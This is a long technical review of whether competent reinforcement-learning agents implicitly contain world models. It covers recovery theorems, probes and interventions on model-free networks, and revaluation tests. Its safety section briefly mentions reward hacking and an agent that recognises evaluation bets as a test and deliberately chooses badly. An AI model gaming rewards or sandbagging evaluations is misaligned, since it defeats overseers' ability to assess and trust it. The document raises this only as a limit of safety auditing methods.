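Even if an observer can recover the whole transition function from an agent, the resulting model may exist only on the observer's computer. Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a sufficiently general agent "must have learned an implicit world model", and Letcher and colleagues suggest that goal-conditioned learning is implicitly a hybrid of model-free and model-based methods. The reasoning seems to rest on three premises:

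- Competence at enough goals fixes the dynamics, because only one transition function fits the agent's values or policy, at least approximately.
- An agent encodes whatever its values or policy fix.
- An agent that encodes the dynamics is implicitly model-based.

The theorems support the premise about competence. The other two premises depend partly on what "encode" and "model-based" mean, so hard cases are a better test of them than proofs.

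### What kind of competence the proof tests

Perfect performance at one goal isn't enough to determine the environment's dynamics. A chess endgame table covers every position with only a few pieces left. If it listed a best move for each position, a program could use it to play perfectly without containing the rules of chess. (Real tables usually store the value of each position instead, so a program that uses one must still apply the rules one move ahead.) Programmers would need the rules to compute such a list, but not to use it. If the moves had arbitrary labels, an observer generally couldn't tell from the list which position each move leads to. This example doesn't contradict the theorems, because they require competence at many goals, but it does contradict the broader idea that excellent play always requires a model.

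Cifuentes doubts that the many goals test whether an agent can move intelligently. The agent can wander at random after its first move, so the bets test whether it can judge which of two events is more likely.

One agent in the slippery maze might store the probability of every transition, calculate the better bet from them, make the matching first move and then wander. It would win as often as any agent could, but never take a sensible route anywhere. Another might always take the quickest route between two squares, but bet on "at most k" whatever the odds. The extraction would recover the dynamics from the first agent and return zero for every probability from the second, although most people would call the second more capable.

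This makes the theorem less surprising. Choosing between "at most 6" and "more than 6" successes in ten attempts is close to answering a question about the probability of success, so an agent that makes a series of such choices correctly has practically stated that probability.

Richens and colleagues could reply that a general agent should be able to handle these bets among its other tasks, and that many other sets of tasks are likely to have the same effect. For some movement goals, the best plan does depend on the odds. In one of Cifuentes's examples, five states form a row, and continuing in the same direction from either end leads back to the middle. The actions "left" and "right" sometimes fail, with different probabilities. The agent must reach either end and be back in the middle on the very next step, so its best plan is to keep going in the more reliable direction. Its route shows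 which action is more reliable, but not by how much. Letcher and colleagues recover exact probabilities from more ordinary goals, but they need the agent's values as well as its actions.

### What it takes to encode a model

A complete DG table for the six-square maze and the maze's transition function are "informationally equivalent", in Richens and colleagues' phrase, because each determines the other. It is less clear whether that is enough for the table to encode the maze. The product of two large primes also determines the primes, but nobody can in practice compute them from the product.

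An encrypted model raises the same problem. Suppose a program reaches F by following a stored list of moves, and also contains the full transition table in an encrypted file whose key the programmer has lost. If only one key turns the file into a meaningful table, the file determines the dynamics, yet neither the program nor anyone else can use it. A sensible definition of encoding must therefore limit how much work decoding may take. The recovery methods do well by this standard, since they require only a short series of bets for each transition or solving some linear equations.

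Whether decoding finds a model also depends on where one looks. Suppose a second program has the key, decrypts its table before each move, plans with it and then erases the readable copy. This program clearly uses a model. An observer could recover the dynamics by offering it bets, but a researcher who examined only its stored files would find what looked like noise.

The extraction procedures are given a good deal of information to start with. P-learning gets the states, rewards, discount factor and policy, and the betting algorithm gets the states, the actions and a language for stating goals about them. Richens and colleagues call their algorithm unsupervised because it learns about the transitions only from the agent's policy. By contrast, researchers usually train a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's activations, on examples labelled with the correct answers,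 so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together.

Keeping the extractor fixed and changing the agent separates their contributions. Suppose one agent has a perfect DG table for the maze as it is, and another has one for the same maze without the wall between B and E. The same procedure infers from the first table that "down" in B leaves the agent in B, and from the second that it leads to E. Since only the tables differ, the content of the model must come from the agent, although the extractor supplies its form.

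This is harder to establish when the values are poor, because P-learning can fit a model to almost any numbers. Suppose an agent moves between a kitchen and a hall, has one action in each room and gets a reward of 1 for arriving in the goal room. With γ = 0.5, these invented Q-values have nothing to do with any real environment:

| Room | Value for the goal "kitchen" | Value for the goal "hall" |
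|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hall | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The Bellman equations still have exactly one solution. From the kitchen, the "probabilities" of going to the kitchen and the hall are about 0.12 and 0.51. From the hall, they are about 0.85 and −0.05. Letcher and colleagues call such a result a pseudo-world model. It satisfies the equations, but its numbers aren't valid probabilities. Many extraction networks can output only valid probabilities, so they would not show this warning sign and would instead fail to satisfy the equations exactly.

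When there are more goals than states, the equations become a real test, because arbitrary values will almost never satisfy all of them. An observer could also fit the model to some of the goals and check it against the rest. Letcher and colleagues test the extracted model more directly by planning in it and trying the plans in the real environment.

They describe the agent in their Reacher experiment as having hidden generalisation capabilities, because policies calculated in its extracted model could reach target velocities. But reaching those velocities also took P-learning, a new reward function and a separate planning algorithm. The agent supplied information about the dynamics, and the new ability belonged to the agent and these additions together.

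### Lookup tables and planners

Even if a complete DG table encodes the maze, an agent that just looks up the smallest entry never works out where an action leads. Calling this agent "implicitly model-based" is true by definition if the term means only that someone can recover the dynamics from the table, but false if it means that the agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences.

The best defence against such counterexamples appeals to size. Even in the six-square maze, there are far too many goals of depth 2 for any physical agent to store a separate answer for each. An agent that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. Letcher and colleagues also cite environments in which a small circuit can compute the transition function but computing the optimal Q-values requires an exponentially larger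 one.

The argument is weaker for the goals that the proof uses, because a table could easily hold the answers to the few thousand bets that the maze requires at 50 attempts each. A compact form also doesn't have to be a list of transitions, since a successor representation with the first action as an input contains the same information.

Adam Shimi's 2020 post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* contains a similar discussion about goal-directed behaviour. It discusses a textbook that likens model-based learning to what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what actions lead to, and model-free learning to habit. Shimi linked this to an example by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which one program plays tic-tac-toe by searching through possible moves and another looks up every move in a giant table. Both play identically, but only the searching program seems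 driven by a goal.

Shah replied that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, but that powerful model-free ones often seem to be too, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Shah sees a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed thinking. Shah also described a program that gets through mazes by following the wall on its right. The rule works in every maze without detached walls, and the program seems somewhat goal-directed, though it is hard to see a model in it. Shimi thought a program that learned this rule by itself would have inferred it from a model of mazes. But a Q-learner that sensed only the nearest walls might also find the rule by trial and error.

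Whether an agent is model-based may also be a matter of degree. One measure could be how much of the agent must change when one fact about the environment does. Suppose a barrier stops "right" in B from reaching C, but "left" in C still leads to B. A planner needs to correct only one entry in its transition table, and its choices then adjust for every goal. In the DG table, 16 of the 144 entries become wrong. For example, the distance from A to C for an agent that starts with "right" rises from 2 to 6. The table stores each entry separately, so correcting one leaves the other 15 wrong. A neural network that computes the same distances might share parts of its calculation among them, so it could fall anywhere between the planner and the table.

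### Criteria for having a model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, examine the agent's internals rather than its competence. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function turns its internal activations into a simplified description of the world. A robot vacuum cleaner's network, for example, might have activations from which a weighted sum gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The description must also be a simple function of the real world. Without these limits on complexity, a researcher could do most of the work in the decoding step and credit the network with the result. Li and colleagues add three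 conditions that rule out trivial cases:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function can get the description directly from the network's input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can get it from the network's output. A network that someone trains to report positions will obviously represent positions.
- It is causal if the description predicts some varying aspect of what the network does. Researchers usually test this by changing the activations and observing the output.

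A network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers fixed this neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron therefore had a causal effect on tone, although it didn't determine each character.

Li and colleagues deliberately restrict their definition to descriptions of the current state and leave the effects of actions, which the recovery theorems are about, to future work. A network could meet all their conditions by tracking its position without representing where any action leads. Conversely, a DG agent receives its current square as an input, so its representation of that square isn't learned in their sense, even though the observer can recover every transition from the table.

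Richens and colleagues have a more basic objection to causal tests, in which researchers change a representation and check whether the agent adapts as if the world had changed. They think that expecting this adaptation assumes the agent already has a causal model, so the test risks being circular. But researchers observe whether the agent adapts rather than taking it for granted, and it may not. For instance, changing one entry of the DG table wouldn't produce the coordinated changes across goals that a planner would make.

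A test of recoverability can also miss a model that the agent has. Suppose an agent has a perfect transition table, but a mistake in its search makes it always select the worse bet. For some bets the worse option can't win at all, so the agent's failure rate reaches 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet its choices switch at the same k as an optimal agent's, and an observer who knew about the mistake could infer the probabilities just as precisely. An observer can use an agent's competence to interpret its choices, but the choices can carry the information without it. Richens and colleagues accept that their method may underestimate what a poor planner knows, and that a probe might succeed where their method fails.

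The criteria give these verdicts on the hard cases:

| Agent | Dynamics recoverable from values or policy | Easy to decode from inside | Predictions affect choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of best moves for one goal | generally no | no | no |
| Complete DG table | yes | yes | no, only distances do |
| List of moves plus an encrypted model without a key | generally no | no | no |
| Planner that decrypts its model | yes, if it is competent at enough goals | only while decrypted | yes |
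| Planner with a good model and a faulty search | not guaranteed | yes | yes |

Recoverability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the agent to use a model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

### The good regulator theorem and Savage's theorem

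The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible (technically, minimises its entropy) must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as the model, with the action chosen in each state standing for that state.

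In the maze, one of the best policies for reaching F goes right in A, B, D and E and down in C. If this policy is a model, it merges four different squares and doesn't specify where any action leads. Even a policy that takes the same action everywhere would count as a model. Li and colleagues add that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in realistic settings. The results of Richens and colleagues are more informative because they yield transition probabilities with a bound on the error.

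Representation theorems in decision theory also derive a model from choices. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves as if it had particular beliefs and maximised expected utility. The beliefs and utilities summarise its choices, and the beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues observe that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random, which doesn't need to learn anything about its environment.

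The two results also start from different assumptions. Savage needs a ranking of all the available actions, but a policy reveals only the agent's favourite. Richens and colleagues can recover the true dynamics because they assume the agent succeeds in the real environment, whereas Savage assumes that its preferences are consistent. Neither result shows how the agent produces its choices.

### The claim that there is no model-free path

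Under the heading "No model-free path to general agents", Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model. They conclude that the theorem therefore removes a key motivation for model-free methods and favours designs with an explicit model.

Part of this follows from the theorem. Training an agent to the required standard and then running the extraction is one way to learn a model, and the extraction needs no further contact with the environment. Training the agent therefore needs at least as much data as the most data-efficient way to learn an equally accurate model, whether or not the training method uses an explicit model.

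The same minimum applies to both kinds of method, however, so it doesn't favour either. The theorem allows a model-free algorithm to produce a sufficiently general agent, but implies that the agent's policy will contain the information that a model would. The other reasons for choosing model-free methods, such as their simplicity, still apply. The case for explicit models has to rest on their practical advantages, such as the lower data requirements that Tu and Recht proved for some control problems.

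The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of "general". The agent must keep its failure rate below 1 on every goal that the proof uses, and the agents in the 20-state experiment did not meet this condition. The theorem does not cover an agent that achieves most of what people ask of it but fails completely at some long sequences.

Richens and colleagues present their result partly as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent can often observe what has happened instead of predicting it. That doesn't work for the bets, because the agent must commit before it sees any outcome. Observing may be enough where mistakes are easy to reverse and time doesn't matter, as it is for the program that follows the right-hand wall. Brooks's view is much less plausible for tasks where a single mistake can't be undone.

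### Extracting models for safety checks

Several proposals for AI safety require an accurate model of the environment, for example to check the consequences of a plan before an agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues worry that agents may become capable in environments that people can't model, and they propose extracting a model from the agent. The guaranteed accuracy of the extracted model improves as the agent gets better at long tasks, where they also expect problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, to matter more.

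The approach needs only the agent's choices, so it could work on a system whose internal workings are secret, and the same algorithm applies to every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. A supervisor could then simulate the agent's policy in the extracted model and look for harmful outcomes. Letcher and colleagues similarly hope for auditing tools based on extracted models, and for ways to give an agent new goals when its original rewards turn out to be badly specified.

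But the algorithm needs a list of the environment's states, and it needs goals that refer to those states. People may not know which states to list in an environment they don't understand. If the list leaves out a chemical that makes the floor dangerous, no bet will involve it, and the extracted model won't contain it.

The supervisor must also know that the agent is competent, which is hard to establish without knowing the dynamics. The supervisor could let the agent play out its bets and count its wins, but each bet on "right" in B with 50 attempts would also provide 50 observations of where "right" leads, from which the supervisor could estimate the probability directly. Extraction saves effort only if success on some bets is good evidence of competence on others. This would not hold for an agent that recognised the bets as a test and deliberately chose badly.

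Accuracy matters more for a safety check than for an average score. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 94% chance of success, and the extracted model estimates that chance at 97%. The estimated chance that the whole plan succeeds is then 54%, when the true chance is 29%. Rare accidents may be missing from the model altogether. Richens and colleagues leave scalable extraction methods to future work.

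## Evidence from inside networks trained without a model

Even if a model of the environment can be recovered from a network, the network may not use it. Researchers have therefore looked inside several networks trained by model-free algorithms, including game players and simulated robots that navigate houses, to see how they compute their choices.

### Probes and interventions

A probe learns from labelled examples to read some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most probes only take weighted sums of the activations, so they can't do much of the calculation themselves. If such a probe is more accurate on new cases than one given only the network's input, the network has probably made the quantity easier to read.

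Reading information from a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues point out that a network could hold a world model in one part of its activations and compute its output from another. Suppose also that a network in the six-square maze always chooses "right" in B, and a probe correctly predicts that the agent will be in C next. The activations may contain only the choice of "right", and the probe may have learned where that leads. Correct predictions for actions that the agent doesn't take would be better evidence of a transition function.

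Researchers can intervene by altering the activations so that the probe's output changes, then checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If it does, the representation affects behaviour, but it may still be a command to go right rather than a prediction of where going right leads. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the change may have missed part of the representation or disrupted other calculations. Researchers can also alter the input, for example by deleting an object from a game screen. This doesn't require guessing where the network stores information, but it shows only that the output depends on the object, not how.

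### A model-free agent that seems to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off one, with a small penalty for each step. The training algorithm adjusted a policy and a value estimate directly from experience.

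Their best network, DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with numbers stored for each square. For each move, it updates every square's numbers three times, using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. No part of the design predicts the next board or searches through possible moves.

Guez and colleagues tested for planning by examining the network's behaviour. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to run a learned model forward. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. When they made the trained network wait up to ten steps before its first move, which gave it more rounds of computation on the same board, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network whose memory had no grid structure did not benefit from waiting.

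This is how a planner would behave, but a network might also have learned rules of thumb that take several rounds to apply.

### Plans in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC network. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it or the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer in both cases. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square, yet predicted far better than probes given the board itself. The predictions improved when the network had to wait at the start of a level, as expected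 if it was still working out its plan.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They altered its activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the first step towards the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28–34% for random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the figures were 56–81% and 4–32%.

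The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists of examples in which the decoded plan first follows an obvious but blocked route and then switches to a longer one. This looks like checking a plan and rejecting it, but the examples don't show what causes the switch.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on harder levels. They measured how well each probe predicted the future, using the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect probe. They also measured how often changing the activations had the intended effect on the agent's actions. The "best case" counts an intervention on a move as successful if the agent accepts at least one alternative direction that doesn't obviously ruin the level.

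| Probe | F1 score | Average effect (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86 | 49 | 83 |
| Direction of agent moves | 72 | 7 | 21 |
| Next box to move | 74 | 6 | 15 |
| Next target to fill | 54 | 5 | 13 |

Three of the four probes have little effect on behaviour, although two of them predict quite well. A quantity can therefore be easy to read from a network even if the activations that the probe picks out have little influence on what the network does.

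The network also sometimes paces in circles before making an irreversible push, and its decoded plan changes 60% faster when it paces. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value attached to each competing plan. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value.

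### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels mark paths. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box to the right from there. The network builds its plan as follows:

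1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these pieces of path, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Activity in a "box right" channel spreads one square to the right, which is where the push would put the box. Weaker connections allow a path to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over.
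4. Where several directions compete for the same square, the most active one suppresses the others.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppresses the other, but both stayed active after Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the competing channels. When they multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other trained networks.

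Changing the agent-movement channels directly had the intended effect in 53% of cases, compared with at most 21% using the earlier probe. The probe had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the agent's moves, so it failed partly because the intervention was poor.

The circuit predicts consequences to some extent. Its connections encode where a push moves a box, and its negative values encode that a box can't enter a wall. Both influence which push the network chooses, and they apply to paths it rejects as well as those it follows. The network therefore uses a model of at least one part of the dynamics, the movement of boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only "some components of a transition model", and no one has yet found a part of the network that computes complete future boards.

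It is harder to say whether the network evaluates these consequences. An ordinary planner would give a longer path a lower value, but in this network the activity along a path doesn't fall with its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its usual preference for shorter paths therefore doesn't show that the network compares them. But they also liken the activity to a Q-function, because positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the stronger option is selected. The network's method is probably best described as a heuristic form of search, since it takes shortcuts that a textbook planner wouldn't but relies on learned information about what pushes do.

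The network's design probably made this information easier to learn. The network uses the same connections at every square, so it has to learn a rule such as "a push to the right moves the box one square to the right" only once. In tests by Guez and colleagues, a network with memory but no grid structure solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

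### Edited states in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed the input instead of the activations. They trained an agent with PPO in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It sees its inventory and the nearby part of the map, and has no memory. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the value of the current state.

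In Crafter, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made three edited copies of each: one without the diamond, one without the pickaxe and one without either. A critic that reflected the rule, rather than merely associating visible diamonds with reward, should value the original state above all three copies. The agent's critic did so in 95.6% of cases. It passed a similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, in 87.7% of 6,567 states. The agent can eat a plant only when it is ripe, and the critic valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of 1,883 states. Values in random order would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time.

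The critic has learned that a diamond and a pickaxe are worth more together. But this doesn't show that it can predict the next state, because many transition functions can produce the same ordering of values, as in the six-square maze when F is the only goal. The critic could learn that facing a diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth about one extra point without representing that the diamond will leave the map and appear in the inventory. All the diamond states come from the moment before the reward, so the critic could have learned their value directly from experience. If it did, we would expect the share of correct orderings to rise during training as the agent became better at collecting the item, and it did rise.

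An incorrect ordering also doesn't prove that the network lacks the relevant information. The critic's value estimates are lower when the inventory is full, because a full inventory is a sign that few achievements remain. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late states, the late inventory lowered the value estimate in both states for 89% of pairs. For stone, this effect outweighs the benefit of having the right tool, so the critic typically gives a state with stone a lower value if the agent has the wooden pickaxe needed to collect it. Yet the trained agent collects stone in practically every episode.

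Even if the critic contained a model, the agent wouldn't use it when acting, because PPO uses the critic's estimates only to train the policy. The policy's own behavior can look like foresight. The agent ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava, almost always when its food, water or energy was low. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas running out of food or water lowers the agent's health and therefore its reward. But an agent could learn to do this by trial and error over billions of steps without predicting anything. All these results come from a single trained agent, except that a variant with a penalty for dying no longer sought out the lava.

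A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict the next inventory from the critic's activations, for several possible actions, then change that prediction and see whether the value changes too.

### Maps in navigation agents

Unlike the Sokoban and Crafter agents, the simulated robots in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) had a separate goal input. They moved through virtual copies of real houses and received the coordinates of a new destination on each trip. They were blind, sensing only their own movement, and were trained with a model-free algorithm and rewarded for progress towards the destination. In unfamiliar houses they reached it on 95% of trips. Their paths scored 62.9% for efficiency, on a scale where the shortest path scores 100% and a failed trip scores zero.

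Wijmans and colleagues used a probe to predict from an agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision. The probe was 98% accurate, although the agent had no collision sensor. They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the area around the agent's path from its memory at the end of the trip. The overlap between the predicted and actual free space was 32.5% of their combined area, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path. The agents had therefore learned to store information about the layout. Their memories held less information about detours than about the rest of the path, so what they stored also depended on the task.

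In another experiment, a second agent started the same trip with the first agent's final memory. It reached an efficiency of 85%, skipping detours and crossing areas the first agent had never visited. The transferred memory explains only part of the improvement, because second agents that started with a blank memory or an untrained network's memory still scored about 72%, well above the first agent. The transferred memory was equally useful for the return trip. Even without sensor readings, the second agent could often complete trips of up to five metres.

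The transfer shows that the memory contains useful spatial information, but the second agent was trained with such memories, so it may use them in ways that the first agent didn't. The first agent does need its memory for something, since it almost never succeeded when it could remember only one step, and its performance kept improving until it could remember about 1,000 steps.

A floor plan supplies much of a transition function when forward moves work everywhere except at walls. There is little sign that the agents use it to plan whole routes. A decoder could predict an agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but not much further ahead. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a blind agent in an unfamiliar house can't know which walls will force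 it to turn back.

Agents with a depth camera produced mixed results. The floor plan decoded from a trained agent's memory was slightly worse than one decoded from an untrained network's memory by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better by another measure of accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the way ahead has less need to remember the layout, even if it has just as many destinations.

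### The effect of more goals

The clearest evidence that model-free training can produce a network that learns and uses a model comes from Sokoban, where the agent had a single reward function. This shows that a separate goal input isn't necessary. But the targets and walls change with every Sokoban level, so the network had to solve hundreds of thousands of different problems under the same rules. That may encourage it to learn a model in much the same way as training on many goals would.

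The navigation agents were trained on many goals, but also in many houses. In a control experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to reach many destinations in one house, with fixed coordinates. These agents took almost perfectly efficient routes in that house and failed completely in others. They are closer than the multi-house agents to those in the recovery theorems, which pursue many goals in one environment. Wijmans and colleagues say the single-house agents memorised the shortest paths, but do not report trying to decode a map from their networks.

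To isolate the effect of goals, researchers would have to train the same network in the same environment on different numbers of goals, with the same amount of experience, and then compare the results of probes and interventions. None of these studies does this. Letcher and colleagues varied the number of goals in FourRooms, but they examined models extracted from Q-values, not the network's activations. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports that probes can predict future state transitions better from a robot-control network's activations than from its raw input embeddings, and that this requires training on diverse datasets. But diverse data can add environments as well as goals.

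The closest controlled experiment comes from outside reinforcement learning. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained language-model-style networks to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by an arbitrary code number. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities and the angle formed by three. The cities' coordinates never appeared in the training data, but all the answers depended on them.

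A linear probe could usually recover the cities' coordinates from a network trained on just one task. Training on more tasks made separately trained networks represent the cities more similarly, even when the networks had no task in common. In most of the layers that Park compared, the similarity score reached about 0.85 out of 1 with two tasks and barely changed with a third. Networks trained on one task were about as accurate on it as networks trained on more, so the extra tasks changed their representations of the cities more than their accuracy. Networks could not learn to judge whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they could when trained on it alongside any other task.

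These networks predicted text and took no actions, so they had no transition function to learn, but Park's follow-up experiment is still relevant to what many-task training can achieve. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks, added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic, and taught the network about them mainly through one task. When that task was angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but when it was distances, the network could use them only for distances. If all seven tasks had relied on one shared map, adding the new cities to it through either task should have made them usable in the others.

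## How agents behave when rewards or the environment change

Park used imaginary cities to test whether information learned through one task would carry over to others. Psychologists study a similar question in animals with revaluation tests, in which they change rewards or transitions after training and see whether behaviour adjusts without further practice. An agent that works out the consequences of its actions should adjust at once, whereas one that relies on stored values should carry on as before. The tests don't require access to the agent's internals, so researchers can use them on rats, people and neural networks. But an agent can pass some of these tests without planning, and an agent that has a model can still fail them.

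### What each kind of learner should do

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the classic test of how animals respond when a reward loses its value. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. In the final test the levers deliver no food, so the animal can't learn anything new from pressing them. If it represents which lever brings which flavour, it should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness. If it has stored only how good each lever has been, it should treat the levers alike. Animals tend to avoid that lever when tested early in training but may not after long training, which researchers have interpreted as a shift from model-based to model-free control.

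A six-room layout separates more kinds of learner. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains 10 coins. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains 1 coin. With practice, any competent learner prefers to start in room 1. It then practises from rooms 3 and 4 only, and discovers one of two changes: either the coins in rooms 5 and 6 have been swapped, or room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Either change makes room 2 the better start.

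| Learner | After the coins change places | After the doors change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | still prefers room 1 | still prefers room 1 |
| Successor representation | switches to room 2 | still prefers room 1 |
| Goal-conditioned distances | switches if it receives the new goal | still prefers room 1 |
| Planner with an up-to-date model | switches to room 2 | switches to room 2 |

The Q-learner has not returned to room 1, so its stored value for that room stays high. The successor representation links room 1 to room 5. This link is still correct after the coins move but wrong after the doors change, and the agent has to pass through room 1 again to correct it. The distances in a goal-conditioned agent have the same weakness. An agent can reach new goals in an unchanged environment by looking up a different column of a table, so its success there is poor evidence of planning.

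Blocking a path has the same effect as changing the doors, because every stored distance that relied on the path becomes wrong.

Background updates complicate these predictions. Suppose the Q-learner has a replay buffer and time to use it before the test. The buffer contains the step from room 1 to room 3, and room 3 now has a lower value. Replaying that step lowers the value of room 1, so the agent passes both tests. Conversely, an agent with a model may fail. Sutton's Dyna-AHC had a model but still earned almost no reward after its short path closed.

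Momennejad and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2017 with people, who adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. The successor representation fits this result better than Q-learning or ideal planning does. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that temporal-difference learning can produce choices that look model-based if it operates on predictions of future states.

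A planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions would show the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the six rooms, one visit would change its estimate for room 5 from 10 coins to 1.9 and its estimate for room 6 from 1 to 9.1, so it would switch immediately. But after one trip through each changed door, it would give the new destinations a probability of only 0.3, so it would value room 3 at 7.3 coins and room 4 at 3.7, and still prefer room 3. After a second trip through each door, the probability would be 0.51, just enough for it to switch. So worse adjustment to changed transitions doesn't rule out planning unless the experimenter also knows how well the participants have learned the change.

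### Learning without rewards

An agent can also learn about an environment before it contains any rewards. Suppose the agent explores the six-square maze without rewards and then finds food in F. A basic Q-learner starts almost from scratch, because unrewarded steps left its values at zero. A planner can use the map it has built to find a route to the food from any square.

A successor representation also benefits from the exploration, but how much depends on how the agent explored. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* studies unrewarded learning in these terms. If the agent chose moves at random and γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 in F gives the squares these values, provided that trips don't end there:

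- 3.29 for F
- 1.80 for C and E
- 1.11 for B and D
- 0.90 for A

From any starting point, moving to the neighbour with the highest value leads to F by a shortest route. But if the agent had explored by walking around the ring in only one direction, from A through B, C, F, E and D, it would give A a value of 1.56 and E a value of 1.26, because E is five steps from F in that direction. Starting from D, it would then take the four-step route through A, although the route through E takes only two steps. A planner with the same experience would know that D borders E, but would have to guess that it could move from D to E, because it had only moved from E to D.

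### The two-step task

A standard revaluation test gives only one result per subject, because the change surprises them only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that produces a small revaluation on every trial. The player chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and to a red screen otherwise, while right does the reverse. Each screen offers another choice between two options, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly during the game.

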